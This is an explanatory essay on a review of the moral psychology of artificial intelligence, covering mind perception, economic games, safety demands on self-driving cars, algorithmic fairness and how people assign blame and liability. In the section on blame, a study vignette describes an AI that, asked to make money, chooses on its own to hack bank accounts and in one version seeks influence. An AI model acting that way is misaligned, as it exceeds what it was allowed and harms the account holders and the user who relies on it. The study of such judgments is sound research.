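# Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff on the Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence

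## What does the review cover, and what kind of evidence does it rest on?

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong, including whom they blame, whom they help, and which harms they will accept. Researchers have more recently applied its methods to artificial intelligence. They ask, for instance, how people react when software misdiagnoses a patient, or whether people share money with a computer as they would with a stranger. These experiments study the people involved and cannot settle whether a machine can really be guilty or suffer.

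*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, is a review article in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, published online on 18 September 2023 and in the journal's 2024 volume. Jean-François Bonnefon works at the Toulouse School of Economics for the CNRS, the French national research organisation; Iyad Rahwan heads a research centre on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin; and Azim Shariff is a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. The three had already worked together for years on the ethics of self-driving cars, and they ran several of the experiments they review.

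Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff argue that machines are a new category for moral psychology. People's moral intuitions grew out of a very long history of dealing with humans, other animals and supernatural beings, and that history did not prepare them for a car that chooses whom to endanger or software that offers to cooperate.

### Agents, patients and proxies

Bonnefon and colleagues sort the experiments by the machine's role. A *moral agent* performs actions that others can judge right or wrong, and a machine fills this role when its actions affect people. A *moral patient* is someone or something that others can treat well or badly, and a machine fills this role when people act on it. A *moral proxy* is a machine through which one person acts on another. The proxy may be a delegate, as when a seller lets an algorithm set prices, or a disguise, as when software removes the foreign accent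 from a call-centre worker's voice.

Bonnefon and colleagues further divide moral agents into implicit and explicit moral machines, building on a 2006 article by the philosopher James Moor. An *implicit moral machine*, such as a program that diagnoses cancer, has no moral question to settle, but its mistakes can harm people. What matters is how often it fails and whom the failures harm. An *explicit moral machine* must settle a moral trade-off. Their example is kidney exchange. A patient often has a spouse or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is a poor match. An algorithm searches a database of such pairs for swaps that give each patient a compatible kidney from someone else's donor. Besides the number of transplants, it weighs the patients' ages, their time on the register, their distance from the hospital and their chances of finding a donor elsewhere, and some patients stay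 on the waiting list because of those weights.

A self-driving car can be an implicit moral machine, an explicit one or a moral patient, because these labels describe situations more than devices. It is an implicit moral machine if it fails to detect a pedestrian. If it moves over to give a cyclist more room and so brings its own passenger closer to a truck, it is an explicit one, because it has redistributed risk between people. It is a moral patient when a human driver cuts in front of it, knowing it will always brake.

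### What people see in a machine

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff use the philosophically loaded terms "agent" and "patient" to organise findings, and write that they have "nothing to contribute to philosophical debates" about whether machines deserve either label. *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, a proposal for research on machine sentience, makes the same distinction between perception and fact, stating that how people experience a system is no evidence that the system feels anything.

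Bonnefon and colleagues use the term *mind perception* for the degree to which people see something as having a mind, and they treat it as a position on two continuous dimensions rather than a choice between two categories. The idea goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which volunteers judged pairs of characters that included a frog, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot. Their answers varied mainly along two dimensions. *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, and *experience* is the perceived capacity to feel such things as pain, hunger and joy. An ordinary adult was rated high on both, while a dog was rated high on experience and low on agency. The robot was rated moderate on agency and low on experience. God was rated high on agency and low on experience, at least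 by North Americans, but this picture of God may be much less common elsewhere, according to a comparison with Fiji in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*.

These positions affect moral judgments. In *Two dimensions of mind perception*, Bower reported for *Science News* that volunteers thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and that they most wanted to spare characters high in experience from harm. If people see machines as having some agency and almost no experience, we would expect them to hold machines to account more readily than they protect them. People seem to see current chatbots much as they saw the 2007 robot. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises earlier work as finding that people attribute moderate agency and minimal experience to them.

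Researchers use questionnaires to measure how much agency and experience people attribute to machines. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated 18 statements about a robot named George, such as whether George can make plans or experience fear, on a seven-point scale. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asked mock jurors only four questions about the AI systems they use in their own lives, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the two answers about planning and self-control into an agency score and used the two about pain and pleasure for an experience score.

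Psychologists still argue over the number of dimensions. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) argues that agency and experience may capture how people tell a dog from a robot, but not how they divide up mental life itself. In the first experiment of the study of George, the ratings fell into three groups, and the researchers got agency and experience only by setting the analysis to produce two. This disagreement has little effect on the review, because Bonnefon and colleagues use the two dimensions only to explain their terms. It matters more for later studies that use agency and experience scores to explain why people blame or spare a machine.

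### Stories with one detail changed

Much of the evidence comes from *vignette experiments*, in which people read a short scenario and judge it. For example, a scenario might describe a car that fails to stop at a crossing and injures a pedestrian. Half of the participants read that a human was driving and half that an automated system was, with the rest of the text identical. They then rate how much blame the driver deserves. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a reliable difference between the two average ratings must come from whether the driver was a human or an automated system.

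Researchers can vary several details at once, but they then need more participants. The Moral Machine experiment, an online study of unavoidable crashes, drew millions. The method is cheap and can be used to study machines that nobody has built. But participants have nothing at stake, and small changes in wording can affect the results. People may answer differently when asked what a self-driving car should do in general than when asked what it should do with them on board.

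### Games played for money

In economic games, players make choices that determine how much real money each of them takes home. Researchers compare the choices people make with a human partner and with a machine. The gap in cooperation between the two is the *machine penalty*.

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect (act selfishly). Players earned points worth two US cents each.

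| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70 points each | participant 0, partner 100 |
| **Participant defects** | participant 100, partner 0 | 30 points each |

If the partner cooperates, a participant earns 100 points by defecting and 70 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the participant earns 30 points by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So a player who cares only about money defects whatever the partner does. Two such players earn 30 points (60 cents) each, when they could have earned 70 points ($1.40) each by cooperating.

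In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) apply the dilemma to driving. A broken-down truck leaves a gap just wide enough for two oncoming cars to pass if both go slowly. A driver who expects the other to slow down can gain time by pushing through, but if both push through, both have to stop.

In the *trust game*, the players move in turn. In the version Karpus and colleagues used, the first player can end the game at once with 30 points each, or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first. The second player already knows that her partner has cooperated, so fear of betrayal cannot explain a selfish choice. In the classic version, one player sends any part of a sum of money, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back.

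The *dictator game* is simpler still. One player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split, so fear of retaliation can't explain any generosity. A *public good game* involves a group. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any of it into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If all four give everything, each ends up with $20. If one gives nothing and the other three give everything, the one who gave nothing ends up with $25 and the others with $15.

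In their 2021 study, Karpus and colleagues also asked participants to predict what their partner would do. This shows whether people who defect against a machine do so because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and are happy to take advantage, which their choices alone would not show. They had each participant play only once, because in repeated play people also think about their reputation and about reciprocating.

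Unlike a person, a machine that plays a game for money has no use for the money. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a survey of 160 experiments with such games, 82% of which had instructions that left out what would happen to the machine's earnings. They defend the method by arguing that no other currency would work better, and that people accept that a machine can "want" money in the sense of having a program that seeks it. This defense is only partial, because a participant who guesses that the machine's share goes back to the laboratory has a reason to keep more for herself that may have little to do with how she regards machines.

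### Two meanings of trust

The word "trust" has two meanings in this literature. In the work on implicit moral machines, it means relying on a machine that serves you, as when a patient accepts an algorithm's diagnosis or a passenger lets a car drive. The worry is that the machine will make a mistake. In a game, trust means giving up a safe payoff in the hope that another player will return the favour, at the risk that they will act selfishly.

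Karpus and colleagues observe this boundary in their 2025 study, which covers only machines that are somebody else's tool, such as another person's automated car in busy traffic. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), a game-theory paper, raises a further doubt about the classic trust game, which may measure a willingness to take risks blindly more than trust because strangers play it only once. The two kinds of trust can also differ within one person, who might happily ride in a self-driving car and still push in front of one. A hospital that wants to know whether patients will accept automated diagnoses therefore learns little from a trust game.

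### A narrative review, written as ChatGPT spread

Bonnefon and colleagues wrote a narrative review. They describe and compare experiments and say where the findings seem to agree, but they do not pool the results into an average effect with a margin of error, as a meta-analysis would. The percentages they report come from individual studies. The review can show that several experiments found effects in the same direction, but not how large the effect typically is or whether studies that found nothing went unpublished.

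Much of the evidence, especially on blame, concerns self-driving cars, and the authors caution that some of those patterns may not carry over to other domains. Most of the experiments appeared in 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT came into wide use. It gained more than a hundred million users within weeks of its launch, while the authors were writing. They call their discussion of machines as disguises the shortest and most speculative part of the article, and they describe any review of such a fast-moving field as a snapshot.

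### Experiments on technologies that do not yet exist

Many of these studies asked people about machines they had never encountered. Two years later, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) defended the practice in *Nature*. Their paper, *The science fiction science method*, starts from the Collingridge dilemma: society has the most power to steer a technology while it is new, which is also when it knows least about the effects. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have hardened around the technology. The paper proposes simulating the future technology, randomly assigning present-day participants to different versions of it, and measuring what they do.

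They concede that such experiments cannot have ecological validity in the strict sense, meaning that laboratory results predict behaviour in the real world, because the world in question does not exist yet. They see three ways for a prediction to fail:

- Participants may misjudge how they would feel or act, since people find it hard to forecast their emotions even in familiar situations.
- Experimenters may picture the wrong technology. Surveys some 20 years ago asked how people felt about nanotechnology that boosts the brain, and the field went elsewhere.
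- Society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

Rahwan and colleagues recommend more realistic simulations to counter participants' failures of imagination. A bare vignette leaves gaps, which some readers fill from films and novels. Researchers can supply more context, build mock apps, or put people in virtual reality. They can also have a hidden human operate a robot that appears to act by itself, as one research team did to give participants a robot boss. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an elaborate simulation may nudge participants towards the experimenters' own vision of the future.

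More immersion doesn't help if the technology is imagined wrongly or society changes. To address these problems, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff advise researchers to choose topics with care. The technology should exist at least as a small-scale prototype, its effects should appear quickly enough for an experiment to detect, and it should not transform everything at once. AI as a whole fails that last condition, as they more or less grant when they suggest breaking it down into narrower applications such as self-driving or medical triage. They also want researchers to guard against false precision, because officials may fixate on a highly uncertain number.

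The advice is sensible, but the article offers little evidence that the method predicts well. Its leading example is the authors' own work on self-driving cars, which began with written scenarios in 2016. By 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, so researchers could have begun to compare what participants had said with what riders and other road users did. Rahwan and colleagues instead credit the studies with informing public debate, policy recommendations and legislation, which is evidence of influence rather than of accurate prediction.

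## What do people require of a machine before they let it make decisions that can harm?

An obvious standard for an implicit moral machine is that it should make fewer harmful mistakes than the people it replaces. Several policy reports on self-driving cars adopt this standard, and Bonnefon and colleagues see a moral case for it, because an imperfect machine could save people who would die while we waited for a flawless one. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that allowing self-driving cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. Most people, however, say they want the machine to be much safer than that.

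### Error rates and crash rates

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about four kinds of prediction: whether a borrower will default, whether an offender will commit another crime, whether an applicant suits a job, and whether an insured person lives healthily. One question asked respondents how many of 100 insolvent people a credit agency would classify as solvent, and the largest number of these errors they would accept. Respondents expected algorithms to get about 20 to 30 cases in 100 wrong and would accept only 5 to 7.

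According to the review, people surveyed by Rebitschek and colleagues believed that human experts err 20–30% of the time when predicting credit default or reoffending, but required machines to err less than 10% of the time. This overstates the contrast between humans and machines. The survey did not ask how often experts err on credit, and where it asked about both experts and algorithms, the answers differed little. Respondents over 29 tolerated one or two more mistakes per 100 from a human than from a computer program, while younger ones tolerated about four more from the program. The survey is good evidence that people set a strict standard for predictions about people, but much weaker evidence that they apply it only to machines.

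An error rate of 5 to 7% can also allow more harm than it seems to. In Germany, about 21 in 1,000 consumers default within a year. On average, respondents would let the algorithm miss one of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who pay their debts. Nearly three-quarters of the 78 people flagged would then be reliable payers. A regulator who sets a maximum error rate therefore needs to know how common the predicted event is.

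There is better evidence that people hold machines to a special standard in driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports two representative surveys of Americans, which the review describes as if they were one. In the first, of 1,745 people, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To seem as safe as that respondent, a self-driving car would have to prevent about two-thirds of all crashes. A car 10% safer than average would prevent only a tenth of them, and only 11% of respondents were willing to ride in one.

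Some of these drivers may be right about themselves. If one driver in ten caused every crash, the other nine would all be safer than average. Shariff and colleagues therefore asked the 896 people in their second survey to rank themselves against other drivers, since only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

Overconfidence explains only part of the demand for safer self-driving cars. In a third study, with 1,925 online participants, people wanted a human driver for a ride-sharing service to be safer than 68% of drivers on average, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Half of the participants first read that most people overrate themselves, which lowered their view of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but there was no detectable effect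 on what they required of the car, so campaigns to make drivers more modest are unlikely to persuade more people to use driverless taxis.

### Waymo's record

These demands can now be compared with the record of real cars. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

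An 82% reduction is more than two-thirds, but the survey asked about accidents in general, while Waymo's figure covers only those with injuries. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That 68% reduction is almost exactly what the median American driver claims for himself. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A San Franciscan who believes that her own driving would eliminate two-thirds of crashes would conclude that she is safer than the robotaxi.

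On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and that another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there was no collision and nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still declared an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections.

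The 82% figure does not address that complaint, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. In any case, the department was judging whether the cars would keep repeating a known error, not how often they crashed. A company that plans only for a statistical threshold could meet it and still lose its permit.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis must become "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He also warned that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the recorded miles were driven on a somewhat different version. He advises companies to be open about the technology's limits. Shariff and colleagues likewise doubt that safety is the best selling point. They cite an experiment in which people awarded larger punitive damages to fire victims when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had, apparently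 because they saw harm from a safety device as a betrayal. People could react with the same anger if a car sold as a lifesaver crashed.

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so the strict requirements people state in a survey have not prevented a market from forming. But those passengers chose the service, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the people who avoid it.

### When people prefer the machine

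For some tasks, people prefer a machine to a human. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to require attention to what is particular about the individual. To test this, they had coders rate 93 decision contexts on both conditions.

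Their measure of preference is *d*, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the spread of the responses. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27. Everywhere else they preferred humans, by 0.50 on average. The supplement to the paper gives the results for each combination after the removal of eight outliers:

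| | Little need for personal attention | Strong need for personal attention |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seen as more capable** | 0.27 (AI preferred) | −0.43 (human preferred) |
| **AI seen as less capable** | −0.47 (human preferred) | −0.36 (human preferred) |

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people accept AI for fraud detection and sorting large datasets but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments that fit this pattern. Patients who expect a machine to overlook their unique circumstances prefer a doctor, without asking how well doctors account for those circumstances. They also object that they cannot understand a medical algorithm's recommendation, while overestimating how well they understand a doctor's. A hospital that wants patients to accept automated diagnosis would therefore gain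 more from showing how the system uses the details of each case than from publishing accuracy figures.

The two conditions are a rough guide. Even when both are met, the supplement's 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could still find a preference for humans. Coders rated the tasks, and they may have seen them differently from the people in the original experiments. Qin and colleagues also drew on articles from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot. If they are right, improvements in AI should by now have led people to favour it for impersonal tasks, but changed attitudes much less in medicine or hiring.

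*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion of −0.21. It describes consumer resistance as changing rapidly and often an artifact of how researchers study it. Both meta-analyses are evidence against any single figure for how good a machine must be before people accept it.

### Fairness and the kinds of mistakes

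Two machines with the same error rate can harm different people. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested within two years. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the program was wrong about as often for black defendants as for white ones, but that it more often wrongly predicted re-arrest for black defendants and more often wrongly predicted no re-arrest for white defendants.

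An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program sorts 100 defendants from each of two groups into high and low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, later re-arrested | 45 | 15 |
| High risk, not re-arrested | 15 | 5 |
| Low risk, later re-arrested | 15 | 25 |
| Low risk, not re-arrested | 25 | 55 |

The program makes 30 mistakes in each group, and three-quarters of its high-risk labels are correct in both, so it is fair by those two standards. But among people who stay out of trouble, it wrongly labels 15 out of 40 (38%) as high risk in group A and 5 out of 60 (8%) in group B.

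The cause is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that will be re-arrested, *v* the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *s* the share of future re-arrests that the program catches. The false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless people whom it labels high risk, is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If *p* differs between the groups and the program makes mistakes, then *v*, *s* and the false positive rate cannot all be the same for both groups. A court could apply a stricter cut-off to group A to even out the wrongful labels, but a high-risk label would then mean something different in each group.

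Since no program can satisfy every definition of fairness, researchers have asked people which one they prefer, and the answers vary with the decision. For university admissions, people favour similar admission rates for all demographic groups. For bail, they would rather equalise false positive rates than overall accuracy, which would rule out the program in the example. For loans, they want to prioritise the applicants most likely to repay. These were separate experiments with different methods, so some of the variation may be due to the questions. A legislator could still conclude that a single definition of fairness for all algorithms is unlikely to satisfy the public.

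One might expect people who suffer discrimination to be the most suspicious of algorithms. The review cites several studies that point the other way: groups who feel at risk from biased human decisions may be the *least* averse to machines, seemingly because they distrust the humans enough to take a chance. (People also tend to be less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does.)

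Those groups' experience of discrimination is a good reason to give them a say, but they can't learn from it how well a particular program works, and people in general are badly informed about that. In the German survey, 61% of respondents overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest interactive simulations in which people can try out different algorithms and see how each would affect them. That seems better than either ignoring the preference or treating it as informed consent.

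### Whom to ask about moral trade-offs, and how

An explicit moral machine, such as a kidney-exchange algorithm or a self-driving car that divides risk between road users, needs priorities as well as accuracy. Bonnefon and colleagues treat choosing those priorities as part of *value alignment*, the problem of making a machine's goals and priorities match people's. Psychologists can help by finding out what people's priorities are.

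Ethicists are an obvious group to ask, but they have their own biases and do not always agree. A German national ethics committee failed to reach a consensus on whether a car should save its passengers or other road users. Engineers know what the machines can do, but the car industry avoids the question because any answer could alienate either its customers or everyone else. Industry experts also lean more towards saving passengers than the general population does.

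Future customers' views matter because a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to buy it, and customers name these dilemmas among the main issues that will decide whether they buy one. Pedestrians and cyclists also need a say, because they bear the risk without buying anything. Interests can conflict in the same way when an algorithm allocates kidneys. A patient with a rare tissue type would want it to give great weight to rarity, while one who has waited for years would want it to favor long waits. The review leaves it to others to decide how much each group's views should count.

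Surveying people about these decisions is difficult. Kidney-exchange programs balance up to a dozen priorities. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 possible patients and more than eight million pairs to compare. Participants' answers also depend on whether they imagine themselves as passengers, as pedestrians, or as someone who does not know which they will be. Instead of asking for opinions, some researchers have participants make the decisions in virtual reality.

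The Moral Machine, which Rahwan's group at MIT put online in 2016, got the large number of responses it needed by going viral. Each visitor saw 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and chose who would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected some 40 million decisions from about 4 million people in 233 countries and territories.

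Around the world, participants preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also tended to spare pedestrians over passengers and people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of East Asian and Islamic countries. A cluster of Latin American and French-speaking countries had a stronger preference for sparing women, the fit and people of high status. Participants in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save the rich over the poor. The participants chose to visit a website, so they do not represent their countries as a survey sample would.

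The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the forced choice creates much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. Someone who must choose between killing a man and killing a woman cannot answer that the car should ignore sex. When Bigman and Gray let participants choose equal treatment, most did, for age and status as well as sex.

The Moral Machine's creators published a reply in the same journal. The forced choice has a reasonable defence. People with no preference can choose at random, and over millions of decisions their choices cancel out, so a strong lean in one direction is informative. People may also give the answer that sounds respectable when a question openly mentions sex or status. But a person can save the child when forced to choose and still not want a manufacturer to program cars by age. The Moral Machine did not measure that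 attitude to programming, which matters more for regulation.

### What to do with the answers

Bonnefon and colleagues think public opinion should be considered in deciding how these machines behave, but should not settle the matter alone. They adapt a rule from Savulescu and colleagues (2021) that depends on how much agreement there is among experts and among the public.

If experts and the public agree on an answer, the question is settled. If experts agree and the public is divided, designers should probably follow the experts and explain the reasons in terms people can understand. The choice is harder when the public is united against the experts. Bonnefon and colleagues do not say outright whose view should prevail, but they note that the public's view may rest on bias, which psychologists can test for.

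When experts reasonably disagree about a moral question, it may be right to follow a public consensus. The choice between saving passengers and saving pedestrians seems to be such a case, since the German committee could not settle it and participants in the Moral Machine leaned towards pedestrians. But Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff require the consensus to be free of prejudice and to hold across different methods and demographic groups. A preference for saving people of high status would presumably count as prejudice. The preference for pedestrians has not yet been shown to hold across methods, because people may answer differently when they imagine themselves in the car.

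The rule gives no guidance when experts and the public are both divided. This could easily happen with kidney exchange, where doctors and patients might each be split over whether five more years on the waiting list should outweigh being 20 years younger. The algorithm needs a weight for each factor, so a committee or a legislature would have to choose the weights without a consensus to follow.

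## Who is blamed when machines are involved in harm, and do people cheat more through them?

People tend to blame a self-driving car that causes a crash more than they blame a human driver who causes a similar one, and they judge the crash to be more severe and less acceptable. Bonnefon and colleagues report this pattern from many experiments. The pattern reverses when human and machine fail together. If a semi-autonomous car and the driver supervising it both fail to steer away from a pedestrian, people typically blame the driver most. Bonnefon and colleagues call this *blame reversal* and write that it is not yet clear why it happens, or whether it happens outside driving.

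People are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because they suspect the human of doing it on purpose. A regulator who waits for public anger before investigating could therefore overlook biased software. In dilemmas where an agent can sacrifice one person to save several, people blame a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing to. With a machine, this difference disappears or reverses. A carmaker or hospital that hands such decisions to a machine may thus change which decision the public expects.

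### Who chose to break the law

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied blame outside driving. British and American participants read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 74 points of blame and Brown 50. When other participants read that Brown had told the AI to break into the accounts to get the money, they gave the AI 47 and Brown 87. In a third version, the AI also set the goal, because it had inferred that money would bring it influence. Participants gave this AI 73 and Brown 49, almost the same as when the AI had chosen only the means.

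Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack** | 50 | 74 |
| **AI asks for money, human chooses to hack** | 94 | 26 |
| **Human orders the hacking, AI does it** | 87 | 47 |
| **AI orders the hacking, human does it** | 87 | 57 |

When the instruction was harmless, participants put most of the blame on whoever chose to hack. When the instruction was to hack, they blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. According to the paper's abstract, people judge the human to be more of a cause even when both do the same thing. A human who chose to hack got 20 points more blame than an AI that did. But an AI that chose to hack still got more blame than a user who had only asked for money.

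The comparison is weaker because Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately instead of randomly assigning people to each set. They also called the user who ordered the hacking "malicious" and the AI that ordered it "rogue", which probably raised the blame for giving the order.

The choice of means explains, at best, part of the blame reversal in driving. This is an inference, because Carro and Lagnado did not test it. A driver who supervises a semi-autonomous car has decided to let it drive and can overrule it, so people may see the car as a tool and the driver as the one in charge. That would fit the joint crashes but not the solo ones, because a lone car gets more blame than a lone driver, whereas an AI that chose to hack got less blame than a human who did. Nor does anyone in these crashes choose to hit the pedestrian. Beckers and colleagues (2022),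 whom Bonnefon and colleagues cite, even found that people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. The high standard of safety that people set for self-driving cars may account for the rest of the reversal.

Outside driving, the evidence on whether people blame machines more is mixed. Carro and Lagnado list two studies from 2025. In one, people gave AI systems more responsibility than humans in everyday collaboration, and in the other, they blamed both similarly in mental health care. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 Americans read about a farm manager whose fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. The manager was a human employee, a company or a robot. The type of manager hardly affected how wrong participants rated the action, while whether the manager knew about the pollution had a far larger effect. According to Carro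 and Lagnado, the robot nevertheless got less blame than the human or the company. A proper test of blame reversal would need to compare the same mistake made by a human alone, by a machine alone and by both together.

Real cases also involve the company that developed the system. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado told participants either that the developer had released the AI knowing it could attack banks, or that the developer had not tested it properly. Averaged over both versions, participants blamed the developer more than the user (62) or the AI (59). Adding the developer hardly changed how much they blamed the AI, but they blamed the user less, especially when he had only asked for money. He got less blame in that version even though he had been more careless, leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

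Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans had a similar effect, and blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. A court should therefore expect jurors to blame a user less when lawyers describe the technology as a chain of companies and components.

### Where the machine's share of blame goes

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, so any fault jurors want to give it has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured where it goes in an experiment with mock jurors. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four cases, which included a scam with a cloned voice and the deletion of important business data, and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at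 least once. The AI got a share in 97 of 389 individual verdicts.

Seeing a mind in AI explained little of this. Participants' ratings of the agency and experience of the AI systems they use in daily life correlated only weakly with how much fault they assigned to the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

Nguyen and colleagues next told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for new percentages. Three participants had begun with identical verdicts on a leaked manuscript, and each revised theirs differently:

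| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original verdict of all three** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Deployer takes the AI's whole share** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **Everyone's share grows in proportion** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Victim and user take more, deployer less** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. The figure drops to 27% if proportional growth in the other parties' shares does not count as a shift. The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because some people may have had second thoughts, and no comparison group revised its verdicts with the AI still on the list.

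These percentages determine how much money a victim receives. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share of fault. The victim is owed $90,000 under the verdict where the deployer takes the AI's whole share, and $75,000 under the one where the victim and user take more. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under the second.

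Nguyen and colleagues propose *joint and several liability* for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let the victim collect everything owed from either one. When the researchers explained rules of this kind, with a live calculator showing who would pay what, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold that changed who paid, versus 3 of 131 in the comparison group. This gives little sign that jurors would invent some fault for a rich company. The proposal would not help when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone, as happened in about a quarter of the verdicts that had blamed the AI.

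Colorado has chosen a different rule in its new law on automated decisions, which covers areas such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that in discrimination suits, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility, and that the law adds no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

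Because the rule divides fault between companies, jurors have less room to assign the machine's share to the person it harmed. But that person may still not be fully compensated if one of the companies cannot pay, and the rule does not cover accidents like those in the mock-juror study. Its limit on developers also fits poorly with the intuitions of Carro and Lagnado's participants, who held a developer responsible for a misuse it had foreseen but not intended. The European Union is stricter. From 9 December 2026 it treats AI systems as products, makes companies liable for defects without proof of negligence, and allows joint and several liability.

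### Delegating a lie

If people are judged less harshly when a machine does the harm, they have a reason to use one. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 participants in Germany. Each participant solved puzzles and then decided whether another person's payment would depend on their own answers or on those of a delegate. When a machine delegate failed, the affected person gave the delegator an average reward of about €1.30, compared with €0.85 for someone who had failed at the puzzles personally. Delegating to a human brought no detectable leniency. The evidence for the machine effect is thin (*p* = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether it was larger than the effect of delegating to a human. Participants did not exploit the leniency. The share who delegated was 56% with a machine and 46% with a human, a difference that chance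 could explain.

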